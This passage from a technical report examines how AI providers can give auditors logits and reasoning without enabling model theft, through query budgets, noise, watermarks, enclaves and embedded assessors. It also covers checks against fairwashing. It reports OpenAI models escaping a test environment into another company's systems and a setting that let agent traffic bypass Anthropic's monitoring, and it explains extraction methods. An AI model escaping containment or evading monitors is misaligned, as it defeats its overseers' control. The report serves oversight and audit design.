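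Silva can reduce this risk by calculating her results as the answers arrive and deleting the lists. If she measures perplexity, for example, she needs to keep only one number per text. But nobody can then check her calculation against the original outputs, and the developer may dispute it. She could instead keep an encrypted copy, with the decryption key held by someone else, until the time for objections has passed.

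### RUSI's ratings and safeguards

Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. The result is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. For access to a model's outputs, the ratings are:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Getting the model to ignore its safeguards | High |
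| Theft of the model, including by distillation | Medium |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should have ended | Medium |
| Learning enough about how the model was made to build a similar one | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low |

A medium rating means the access makes the threat meaningfully worse but is not its main cause. By comparison, the risk of model theft has a high rating in the matrix when an evaluator can read the model's weights and other internals.

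The ratings are not enough to determine whether an auditor tier is safe. One row covers everything from the final answer to logits and raw reasoning, so a provider cannot tell how much the risk rises when an auditor receives the more detailed outputs. The ratings are also expert judgements, which the report calls indicative, rather than measured frequencies. The report leaves out government regulators, who would be among the tier's users, and has no category for auditors who pool their outputs.

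Its list of safeguards is more directly useful. Those that bear most on detailed outputs are:

| Risk | Technical measures | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, secure enclaves, no export of data | Staff screening, session logs, rules for storing transcripts | Destruction of data |
| Building a similar model | An interface limited to one defined test | Review of query patterns | Non-compete clause, ban on logging outputs for distillation |
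| Stolen credentials | Multifactor login, hardware keys, minimum permissions | Security training, monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access, notice of breaches |
| Access that continues too long | Automatic expiry | Regular checks, a checklist for ending access | Fixed end date, identification of dormant accounts |

Many of these measures would have helped in the cases above. Automatic expiry might have made the xAI keys useless within days. The measures are weaker against an auditor who has a valid login, a genuine audit to carry out and a buyer for the results. An honest evaluation with full logits already collects the data a copier needs, so reviewers may see nothing unusual in the query patterns. Similarly, the ban on logging for distillation is hard to enforce because Silva has to save prompts and answers as evidence for her findings, and the same file can be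 used to train a model.

### Each additional holder adds risk

Suppose each person with auditor access has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, by any of these routes, and that the leaks are independent. The chance that one person does not leak is 0.99, so the chance that none of n people does is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99^n

For 50 people this is 1 − 0.605, or about 39%. Over five years it rises to 92%.

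| People with access | Yearly chance of a leak at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published a leak rate for AI auditors. The table is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting leaks. Cutting each person's risk to a tenth lowers the overall risk about as much as cutting the number of people to a tenth, and a provider can do both.

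Providers should count the people who hold credentials rather than the firms they work for. Five firms with ten logins each make 50 holders, and suppliers with access to the firms' systems add more. Providers can easily miss some of these people, as happened in the Mythos case. Anthropic chose roughly 48 organisations to receive the model, but the reported access came through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic.

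Leaks are not really independent either. Suppose all 50 auditors use the same login supplier, which has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and nothing else can go wrong. The yearly chance of a leak is then only 1%, but a breach exposes all 50 accounts at once. For a secret that a single account can reveal, such as a model's hidden dimension, this is better than the 39% chance with independent leaks. The risk from a large copying campaign could be higher, though, because the thief would have 50 query budgets to use.

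A leaked credential does not always lead to someone copying the model. GitGuardian found and reported the first xAI key, and a thief may only want to use the model for free. The 39% is therefore the chance that someone could attempt an extraction.

### Cancelling access after the answers are gone

Cancelling a login does not delete answers that someone has already saved, and a thief who has copied the ten-feature credit model can run the copy offline indefinitely. Meta faced an extreme case of this problem after it gave its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023. As Hurel and colleagues recount, the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not delete the downloaded copies by changing its list of approved researchers.

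Revoking a leaked key quickly still matters when copying a model takes many queries. GitGuardian warned the xAI employee 59 days before it messaged the security team. At one query per second, a thief could have sent about 5.1 million queries in that time, more than the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot's entire copying campaign. If xAI had cancelled the key after an hour, the thief could have sent only 3,600.

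A provider can also make a copy outdated by retraining the model. If a lender retrains its model every year, last year's copy becomes less accurate, although a fraudster can keep practising on it while the two remain similar. But retraining does not restore privacy once someone has worked out, for example, that a patient's record was in the training data of a clinic's model.

### When an audit takes more queries than an attack

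A query budget works only if an audit takes fewer queries than copying the model, and the credit model can be copied with only 11. Of the fairness audits run by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the shortest took 75 queries on average and the longest more than 3,000. They audited small neural networks, not a credit formula, but an auditor of the credit model would also have to query the model about enough men and women to compare them. Even a budget of 75 queries would be nearly seven times what the auditor needs to copy the credit model.

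The networks in that study are harder to copy, so a query budget can offer some protection. A network with 100 input features and one hidden layer of 16 units has 1,633 weights and constants. Audits for statistical parity using logits averaged 691 queries on the smaller network trained on ACS census data. That gives fewer equations than unknowns, so an auditor who stopped there could not solve for the weights exactly, though an approximate copy might still be possible. Audits for equal opportunity on the same network averaged 2,829 queries, more than the number of unknowns.

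The length of an audit also varies widely between runs. The standard deviation for those parity audits was 595 queries, so a budget set at the average would cut off many of them. Models close to the legal limit need the most queries, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true gap and the permitted one. The larger ACS network had a gap of 0.092 against a limit of 0.05, and auditors with labels needed 2,349 queries on average. By that rule, they would need about 18 times as many, or 42,000, if the gap were 0.06. A tight budget would therefore help developers avoid a verdict when their models are slightly over the limit.

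For language models, the result depends on which numbers the auditor receives. Silva receives 500,000 lists of logits from her evaluation of 1,000 tasks. If the model's hidden dimension is 8,192, she needs slightly more than 8,192 lists to find it, and she has 8,500 after the seventeenth task. A budget low enough to prevent this would end the evaluation after 16 tasks. If the provider returns only the log-probability of each chosen token, Ellis and colleagues' method needs more than 200 billion tokens, about 400,000 times as many as the evaluation produces.

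| Model and output | Typical audit | What an attacker needs | Can a budget separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-feature credit model, exact scores | 75 to 3,000 queries | 11 queries for a full copy | No |
| Language model, full logits | 500,000 tokens | About 8,200 tokens for the hidden dimension | No |
| Language model, chosen-token log-probabilities | 500,000 tokens | Over 200 billion tokens for an estimate of the hidden dimension | Yes |
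| Language model, text | 1,000 answers | 150,000 to 13 million exchanges in reported copying campaigns | Yes, unless auditors pool their budgets |

A query budget can therefore still hinder someone trying to make a full working copy of a large model. The hypothetical policy in the previous section allowed an external auditor 50,000 queries, a third of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, whose campaign was the smallest of the three. Exchanges that include raw reasoning are probably more useful for copying a model than ordinary ones, so the margin of safety is probably smaller than that threefold difference.

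Four auditors who pooled their budgets would have 200,000 queries. The provider could cap the whole tier instead of each account, but 150,000 queries shared among 50 auditors would give each auditor 3,000, fewer than the 4,000 that Pitsiorlas and colleagues allowed for a single fairness audit. A cap on the tier is practical only if few auditors are active at a time.

### Adding noise to the answers

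A provider can also add a small random error to each number an auditor receives. Suppose the credit model gives an applicant a score of 0.700. The provider adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 for auditors and 0.04 for approved researchers, whom it trusts less.

If the provider draws a separate error for each person, the researchers can pool their answers and average them. Errors above and below the true score partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average of k answers is

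σ / √k

where σ is the standard deviation of one answer. Four researchers together get 0.04 / 2 = 0.02, which is as precise as an auditor's answer. Sixteen get 0.01, twice as precise as anything the provider meant to release. One person can do the same by repeating a query, unless the provider returns the same answer each time.

*Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem for data instead of model outputs. In its setting, a dataset's owner gives several recipients copies with different amounts of noise, and more trusted recipients get more accurate copies. A recipient may combine several copies, either by working with others or because one has leaked. In one example, an organisation's own analysts hold a more accurate copy than the public. If their copy leaks, the owner wants the public to learn no more from both copies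 together than from the leaked one alone.

Their solution is to correlate the noise across the copies, which is easiest to picture as nested noise. The provider draws the auditors' error, say +0.015, and gives every auditor 0.715. It then adds a second error to that answer, say −0.030, and gives every researcher 0.685. The second error needs a standard deviation of √(0.04² − 0.02²), or about 0.035, to bring the standard deviation of the researchers' total error to 0.04.

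Sixteen researchers who pool their answers now have sixteen copies of the same number, 0.685. An auditor who obtains that number also learns nothing new, because it is the auditor's own answer with more noise added. Li and colleagues proved that, when the noise is suitably correlated, attackers who combine copies can't reconstruct the data more accurately than they could from the best copy alone. They measured accuracy by the squared error of the best linear estimate, and assumed that attackers know the averages and correlations of both the data and the noise.

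The method also lets the owner create copies for new levels of trust later, so a provider would not have to decide on every tier in advance. The noise has to be correlated across columns in the same way as the data. If income and loan size usually rise together, for example, errors that move them in opposite directions are easy to recognise and filter out.

The guarantee applies only partly to a model that answers questions. A dataset has a fixed number of entries, but an auditor can keep asking about another applicant, or about the same applicant with one more dollar of income, and each answer has a fresh error. If ten auditors each query 1,000 different applicants and pool the answers, the errors largely cancel when they fit the credit model's weights, just as rounding errors do. Nested noise stops the auditors from finding one applicant's exact score but not from copying the model.

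The errors also cancel out for honest auditors. An error of 0.02 per person hardly affects an average over 2,000 people, so fairness audits based on scores would still work. Like rounding, though, these errors would hide small mistakes in the low risks that a clinical model predicts.

### Tracing a leak to one auditor

Hurel and colleagues list watermarked outputs as a technical safeguard against model theft but do not describe a scheme. A provider could hide a different pattern in each auditor's numbers. For example, it could pick 100 log-probabilities from a standard test and, for each auditor, randomly raise or lower each one by 0.00001. If a file of outputs later appeared online, the provider could compare it with the recorded patterns to see which auditor's copy it matched.

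Two auditors who compare their files will find only the marks where their values differ, about 50 of the 100. They can choose either value at random in those places, but the other 50 marks remain intact. The chance that an innocent auditor's pattern matches all 50 is less than one in a quadrillion, so the provider can still identify both culprits.

If five auditors collude, their patterns all agree in only about six places. In a tier of 50 members, there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the other 45 matches all six by accident. A longer pattern solves this. A file of 500,000 lists of logits has plenty of room for one, but a file of 11 credit scores is too small.

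Thieves can also try to erase the marks. Rounding every value to three decimals removes a mark of 0.00001 and makes the data only slightly less useful to a copier, particularly if the provider has already added noise of 0.02. Larger marks remain after rounding, but they make the auditors' answers differ more, which gives thieves a reason to average them. Nested noise was supposed to make that averaging pointless.

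Raw reasoning needs another method because it is text. The provider can use a secret number assigned to each auditor to determine the model's random token choices. The text then carries a statistical trace linking it to that auditor, though rewording the text can weaken the trace.

A mark also identifies only the account that received the output. If a thief uses Silva's login, the leaked file carries her mark, and she may have to prove that she was hacked. Marks are more likely to deter an auditor with a reputation and a contract to lose than a hacker with neither. Some leaks cannot carry a mark. If an auditor tells a competitor that a model's hidden dimension is 8,192, the number doesn't identify the auditor, because any auditor would have found the same one.

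## Keeping detailed outputs inside a controlled environment

Many of the leaks described so far start with a file of logits or raw reasoning on an auditor's computer. A provider can avoid creating that file by running the auditor's test where the outputs are kept and releasing only the results. An audit of the credit model may need thousands of scores to produce a one-line verdict.

In a clean room, the auditor works under supervision on the provider's premises or network. A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs the auditor's code on the provider's model and hides each side's material from the other. In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

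| | Clean room | Secure enclave | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | The auditor, with test questions and code | Encrypted test and encrypted model | Assessors, usually in the company's offices |
| What the auditor sees | Logits and raw reasoning, on the provider's screens | Only the result | Internal systems, documents and staff |
| What leaves | Screened results and notes | The output of an agreed program | A report, with limited redactions |
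| Who approves the release | The provider's reviewer | Both sides, before the run | The assessors, after the company has proposed redactions |
| What the auditor must trust | The provider's choice of model and its screening | The chip maker, the software and whoever can touch the machine | The company's account of which systems matter |
| What the provider must trust | The auditor's discretion | The same hardware, and its own review of the test code | The assessors' discretion, including about what they overhear |

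### Clean rooms

Other industries have used clean rooms for years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives several examples. Companies planning a merger put competitively sensitive data in an isolated room or computer system that logs all access and lets nobody remove material. In US patent cases, the opposing side inspects source code on the owner's secured computers at a law office and takes no copies. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

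Silva could bring her 1,000 tasks to such a room. The provider's staff check her files and load them onto a company laptop with no internet connection. She runs the tasks, reads the raw reasoning and changes her questions when something looks odd. When she finishes, she asks to take out a table of results and a few quoted passages. A reviewer checks them, and everything else stays in the room.

An auditor could also take a hash of the complete file out of the controlled environment. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the provider later disputes her findings and produces a file, the hash shows whether it is the one she worked from.

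The reviewer's power to remove material can be abused, because the provider could call an embarrassing passage confidential. A contract can limit this by listing in advance what the reviewer may remove and letting Silva state in her report that something is missing. The provider can also watch her work and later patch only the answers she tested. A clean room protects bulk data much better than small details and ideas, because Silva can't memorise 100 gigabytes of logits but will remember some of what she saw, such as a hidden dimension of 8,192 or a clever method from the raw reasoning.

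### A credit audit inside an enclave

An enclave can hide the auditor's questions from the provider as well as the provider's outputs from the auditor. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each side can check what the enclave will do. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into every chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation, a statement containing hashes of the software it is running. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.

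The fairness audit of the credit model would then go as follows:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a short program that scores 2,000 men and 2,000 women and prints the gap between the average scores, with its margin of error.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads.
3. Each side sends the enclave a random number and gets back an attestation that includes it, which rules out an old attestation. Each side then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
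4. The lender sends its ten weights and the constant, and the auditor sends the applicants' records, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. Both sides approve the run, and the program calculates 4,000 exact scores in encrypted memory.
6. The enclave releases the gap and the margin, deletes everything else and shuts down.

Suppose the men average 0.62 and the women 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. The 95% margin of error is

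1.96 × √(0.20² / 2,000 + 0.20² / 2,000) = 0.012

The auditor receives "0.070 ± 0.012", which is enough to show that the gap exceeds a limit of 0.05, without seeing any individual scores or revealing any applicants to the lender. If a rule concerns decisions, the program could also print the gap in approval rates.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want nearly every layer to come from public source code that anyone can rebuild to get the same hash. The chip's firmware is closed source, so both sides still have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

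The lender can show the auditor its scoring formula without the weights, but the developer of a language model may want to keep the code that runs the model secret. The auditor then cannot tell whether that code copies the test questions to the developer. Under the proposed remedy, the developer can black out parts of the code if software in the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

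Because of this secrecy, the auditor has to write the test before seeing any outputs. If the program cannot read the format of 40 out of 1,000 answers, the auditor learns how many failed but not why. One way around this is to put an AI investigator inside the enclave and let it choose each query based on the last answer. GPT-6 Astra's audits of clinical models could have run this way, but releasing the formulas in its reports would reveal most of what the enclave was protecting.

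### What the pilots tested and what they cost

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for research on private data, ran an early test with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so neither side used real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

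In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot evaluation that used real confidential data. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see the test prompts. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unused prompts from a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

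The evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestations. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build needs private signing keys. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to remove, so that code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions.

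The pilot also protected the questions more than the outputs. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, so the pilot did not test whether detailed outputs could be kept from an auditor.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that withholds detailed outputs. The model and the test run inside an Amazon enclave, and only one aggregate result comes out. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors because Amazon's enclaves did not support graphics chips (GPUs). The last column applies the measured speeds and prices to Silva's evaluation of 500,000 tokens.

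| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Silva's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 75 hours, $29 |
| Processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 68 hours, $13 |
| GPU without enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 41 minutes, $0.60 |

The enclave slowed the model by a tenth but needed a larger machine, so processing cost 2.2 times as much as it did without an enclave. It cost about 48 times as much as processing on a GPU, mostly because of the difference in processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary processing. Both papers on OpenMined's software cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown on a GPU, but neither pilot measured it.

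The compressed model was also less accurate, answering 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on a GPU. An auditor who can test only the compressed version is therefore testing a somewhat different model from the one customers use.

Large models also need several GPUs. Nvidia's H100 chips don't encrypt their own memory or the direct links between them (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Its later Blackwell chips protect both (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

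### When someone opens the machine

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to get past an enclave. TEE.fail, an attack from late 2025, undermines that argument. The attacker fits a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard and takes control of the operating system's kernel. After about three minutes, the enclave can no longer be trusted, even on recent hardware from all three big chip makers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, acknowledges that the attack requires physical access but says enclaves are supposed to withstand that.

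Who is at risk from such an attack depends on who hosts the machine. If it is in the provider's data centre, the provider could read the auditor's questions or forge a result, but an auditor who never enters the building still cannot reach the logits. If the auditor hosts it, the provider's weights are at risk. Renting the machine from a cloud company independent of both removes the most obvious motive for an attack. The two sides could also repeat the audit on chips from different makers, so that forging the result would require breaking all of them. However, Schnabl and colleagues warn that breaking any one of the chips would then be enough to steal the model or the test.

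### Why results leak too

An auditor who can run unlimited tests can work out the model even if the enclave is never breached. Suppose the auditor of the credit model fills the men's group with 2,000 copies of one applicant and the women's group with people so deep in debt that the model scores them almost zero. The gap between the groups is then almost exactly that applicant's score. By repeating this with eleven different applicants, the auditor gets the eleven equations needed to solve for the model. Requiring 2,000 different people doesn't help, because the auditor can make each copy's income one dollar higher than the last.

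An auditor can also use realistic groups to find the difference between two women's scores. If the auditor runs the test twice, swapping one woman for the other, the gap changes by that difference divided by 2,000, so multiplying the change by 2,000 recovers it. Rounding the gap to three decimals mostly prevents this, because one person can change the gap by at most 0.0005, but rounding hardly affects the trick with the copies.

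The lender can respond by fixing the test records in advance and capping the number of runs. Each run releases two numbers, the gap and the margin. Five runs release ten numbers, one fewer than the model's unknowns, but would still narrow the possibilities considerably. The cap has to cover all auditors together because, like a query budget, it fails if they can pool their results.

A few numbers can reveal a particular secret about a language model, even though they cannot describe its billions of parameters. For example, a program written to leak information could work out the model's hidden dimension, 8,192, from the logits and hide it in the last four digits of a reported gap of 0.0708192. Reviewers therefore have to read the test code and limit the number of digits it may print.

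Differential privacy gives a more formal limit. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For every set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

In differential privacy, the number ε sets how strict the protection is. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists differential privacy among the techniques OpenMined's audit system draws on.

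The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the answer, here 0.0005. Dividing by an ε of 0.1 gives a noise scale of 0.005. With the common Laplace distribution, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The margin of error on the gap grows from 0.012 to about 0.019. After subtracting this margin, a measured gap of 0.070 would still narrowly exceed the limit of 0.05. The margin also depends on the scores, so the program has to add noise to it too. The ε values of successive releases add up, so a lender that sets a total of 1 can allow ten releases at 0.1 each.

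Differential privacy protects the applicants but not the model. If the auditor submits 2,000 copies of one applicant's record, the guarantee covers a change to just one copy, so the auditor can estimate that applicant's score with a typical error of only 0.007. Hiding the model would require enough noise to mask every gap that another model might have produced, which would make the answer useless. Differential privacy therefore suits audits that use real people's confidential records, but the lender still needs the cap to prevent auditors from copying the model.

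### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The lender could publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its model's weights without disclosing them. It could then run the audit itself and prove that the gap it reports is correct. The auditor would not have to trust a chip maker, but the lender would see the test records.

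For language models, such proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the prototype's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary service needs to process the same input.

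Another system takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 32 billion parameters wrote a given 4,096 tokens. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that this costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, proofs for Silva's 500,000 tokens would cost about $8 and take three hours. They would show that the model wrote the answers, but she would need another proof to show that her statistics follow from those answers.

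Both systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which differs slightly from the version customers use. On one standard text collection, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Twenty audits of 1,000 tasks, with one proof per task, would reach that number. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

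### Assessors inside the company

GovAI's proposal of September 2026 relies on controls on people and buildings instead of cryptography. Charnock and colleagues want outside assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. Assessors could then examine training records and logs of internal use, which no tier of model outputs includes. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

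GovAI claims that having auditors work on site allows deeper access under stronger security. Someone could steal the credentials a remote auditor needs to log in over the internet. On site, the company can supply the computers, escort visitors and keep logits and activations in a secure review room. The argument is reasonable, but it is based on practice in other industries, not on a comparison of leak rates.

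It also applies better to files than to knowledge. The paper accepts that assessors on site will come across more secrets, some by accident, for example in a corridor conversation. It suggests keeping assessors away from unrelated work, screening what they take out, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an assessor might be less of a risk than an employee who can move directly to a rival.

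Two short trials have taken place, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting assessors. In March 2026 one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring. Logits would not have revealed this flaw, which METR considered "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

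The other trial came after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Assessors from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They read transcripts and asked for more, but there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also could not query the model involved, which ordinary customers can do with a public model.

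## Checking that auditors see the same model as the public

Silva's findings apply to the public's model only if the auditor tier runs the same model. The gateway has to authenticate her before it releases raw reasoning, so the provider always knows which queries belong to an audit. The provider could answer those queries with a different model, a stricter filter or other settings.

The auditor and public versions can differ by accident. Engineers might keep the auditor version fixed so that auditors can repeat their tests, while the public version changes every few weeks. They might also leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. Silva would then report accurately on a version that the public doesn't use.

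A dishonest provider could do the same on purpose, which researchers call fairwashing. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the audit interface cannot detect a well-made substitute, because its answers look like those of a model that complies. The paper cites researchers who found that TikTok's official interface differed from what users saw during the 2024 European elections. They noticed the difference because they had a second source to compare.

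### Volkswagen and Llama 4

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

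On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation over software that used sensors to detect emissions tests. Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 cars with the software in the United States since 2008, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*. Regulators found the software after an independent analysis, and EPA decided to test all new vehicles on the road as well. An AI provider can detect an audit more easily, from the auditor's login.

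In April 2025, a dispute arose over a model that Meta had entered in LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed it was the version Meta had released, then noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

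LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the public version to the leaderboard. That version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, a summary of an article by Wiggers.

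heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. The case is therefore weaker evidence of deception than Volkswagen's. An auditor tier could go wrong in the same way, though, if the contract does not specify exactly which version the auditor gets.

### Sending the same queries through both tiers

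The simplest check is to send the same input through the auditor tier and an ordinary customer account. If the auditor tier gives a loan applicant a score of 0.62 and the lender approves everyone above 0.50, the public tier should return "approve". If it returns "decline", the two tiers use different models or different cut-offs.

Suppose the tiers disagree on a share e of all applicants. The chance that n randomly chosen applicants reveal no disagreement is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

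n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3 / e

An auditor needs about 300 matched queries for a 95% chance of catching a disagreement between the auditor and public tiers that affects 1% of applicants, and about 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. If all 300 queries match, the auditor can be fairly confident that the tiers disagree on no more than 1% of applicants. They could still disagree on a smaller share, since an auditor using 300 queries would catch a 0.1% disagreement only 26% of the time.

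The auditor also has to sample enough people from any group the lender might treat differently. If the lender treats women over 60 differently and they make up 2% of applicants, 300 random queries will include only about six of them. An auditor who compares only labels will also miss any difference that does not change the decision. For example, a public model that scores an applicant at 0.55 instead of 0.62 still approves the loan.

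Predictable queries make evasion easier. Reuters reported in a story carried by Carrier Management (2025) that Meta staff identified the search terms people in Japan used to find scam advertisements in the company's public Ad Library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The aim, according to internal documents, was to make such material "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters* reports that a Meta spokesperson told Reuters the company had not set out to mislead anyone and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on its platforms.

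An ordinary account also works only if the provider cannot link it to the auditor. Uber's Greyball program identified regulators posing as passengers and showed them a fake version of the app, in which the cars they ordered never came. After The New York Times exposed the practice in 2017, Uber said it would stop, according to AP's *Uber to ban Greyball tool used to stymie regulators*. Silva could ask unrelated customers to send the matched queries for her. The provider's contract with her should allow this, since its ordinary terms may forbid sharing accounts.

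Sometimes the two tiers do not accept the same inputs. A hiring tool might let auditors enter an applicant's gender but show the public only a form for uploading a CV. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this problem with an income model that strongly favoured men. They changed 32% of the women's negative results to positive on the audit interface, enough to make the model look fair. The auditor guessed gender from first names in the public data, with 94.2% accuracy. Wrong guesses would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons even if the provider were honest, so the auditor had to look for clearly more than that. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparison, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

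### Why language models need a statistical test

Matched queries do not work this way for a language model that chooses tokens partly at random, because the same model can give two different answers to one question. Answers can differ even with the randomness switched off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial services running two open models, set to pick the most likely token each time. None of the answers exactly matched those from the same models on their own computers, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

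Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers instead of two single answers. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both services and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. The test then calculates

difference = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same tier match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different tiers match at 9. The auditor adds the averages for the two tiers and subtracts twice the cross-tier average, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. This difference should be close to zero if one model wrote both sets. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor mixes the answers and splits them at random into two new sets 1,000 times, recalculating the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the random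 splits give a difference of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the tiers are different.

Gao and colleagues used about 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each model being compared. The test typically detected 77.4% of altered models, including models with watermarks and models with weights stored less precisely to save memory. It then flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The test needs only text, so an auditor can compare two tiers of a closed model without its weights.

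The test is much weaker when a provider replaces only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a less precise copy of a Llama model and the rest from the original, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service. On the credit model, 15 matched queries would be enough to notice that 20% of the answers differed.

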